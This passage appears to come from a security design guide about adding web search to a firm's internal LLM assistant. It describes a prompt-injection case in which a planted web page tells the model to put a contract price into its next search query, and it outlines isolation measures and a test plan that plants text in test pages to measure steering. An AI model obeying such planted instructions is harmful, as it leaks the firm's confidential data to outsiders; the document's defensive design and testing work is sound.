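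Suppose the firm wants to add web search to the staff assistant so that employees can research suppliers. The web would be a new source, and anyone who can publish a page can write to it. Strangers' emails have so far been unable to influence the assistant's answers, but with web search, a stranger's web page could.

Adding search would also let the staff assistant send data out, which is the one property in Meta's Rule of Two that it lacks. An attacker could plant a page with instructions to put a contract price in the model's next search query. Writing the query before retrieving private passages protects only the first question, because those passages are still in the model's context when the user asks a follow-up. The output format changes too, because employees will want links to outside pages, which the current design forbids.

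The firm should therefore build a separate web assistant with no access to the wiki, the file store or earlier conversations with the staff assistant. The only private information it can then put in a query is what the employee types, and the firm should tell employees on the page that their question will go to a search company. The assistant's code should strip any text after a # sign from web addresses and show only links that the search returned. The drawback is that employees have to compare web results with internal contracts themselves.

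Before launch, the script that replaces the model should try to open an invented address and search the file store, and the code should block both attempts. The tester should then plant text in the titles, summaries and bodies of test pages and measure how often it changes a supplier comparison. The purchasing team accepted steering in up to 5% of comparisons when planted text came only from brochures, so it has to reconsider that limit for the open web.
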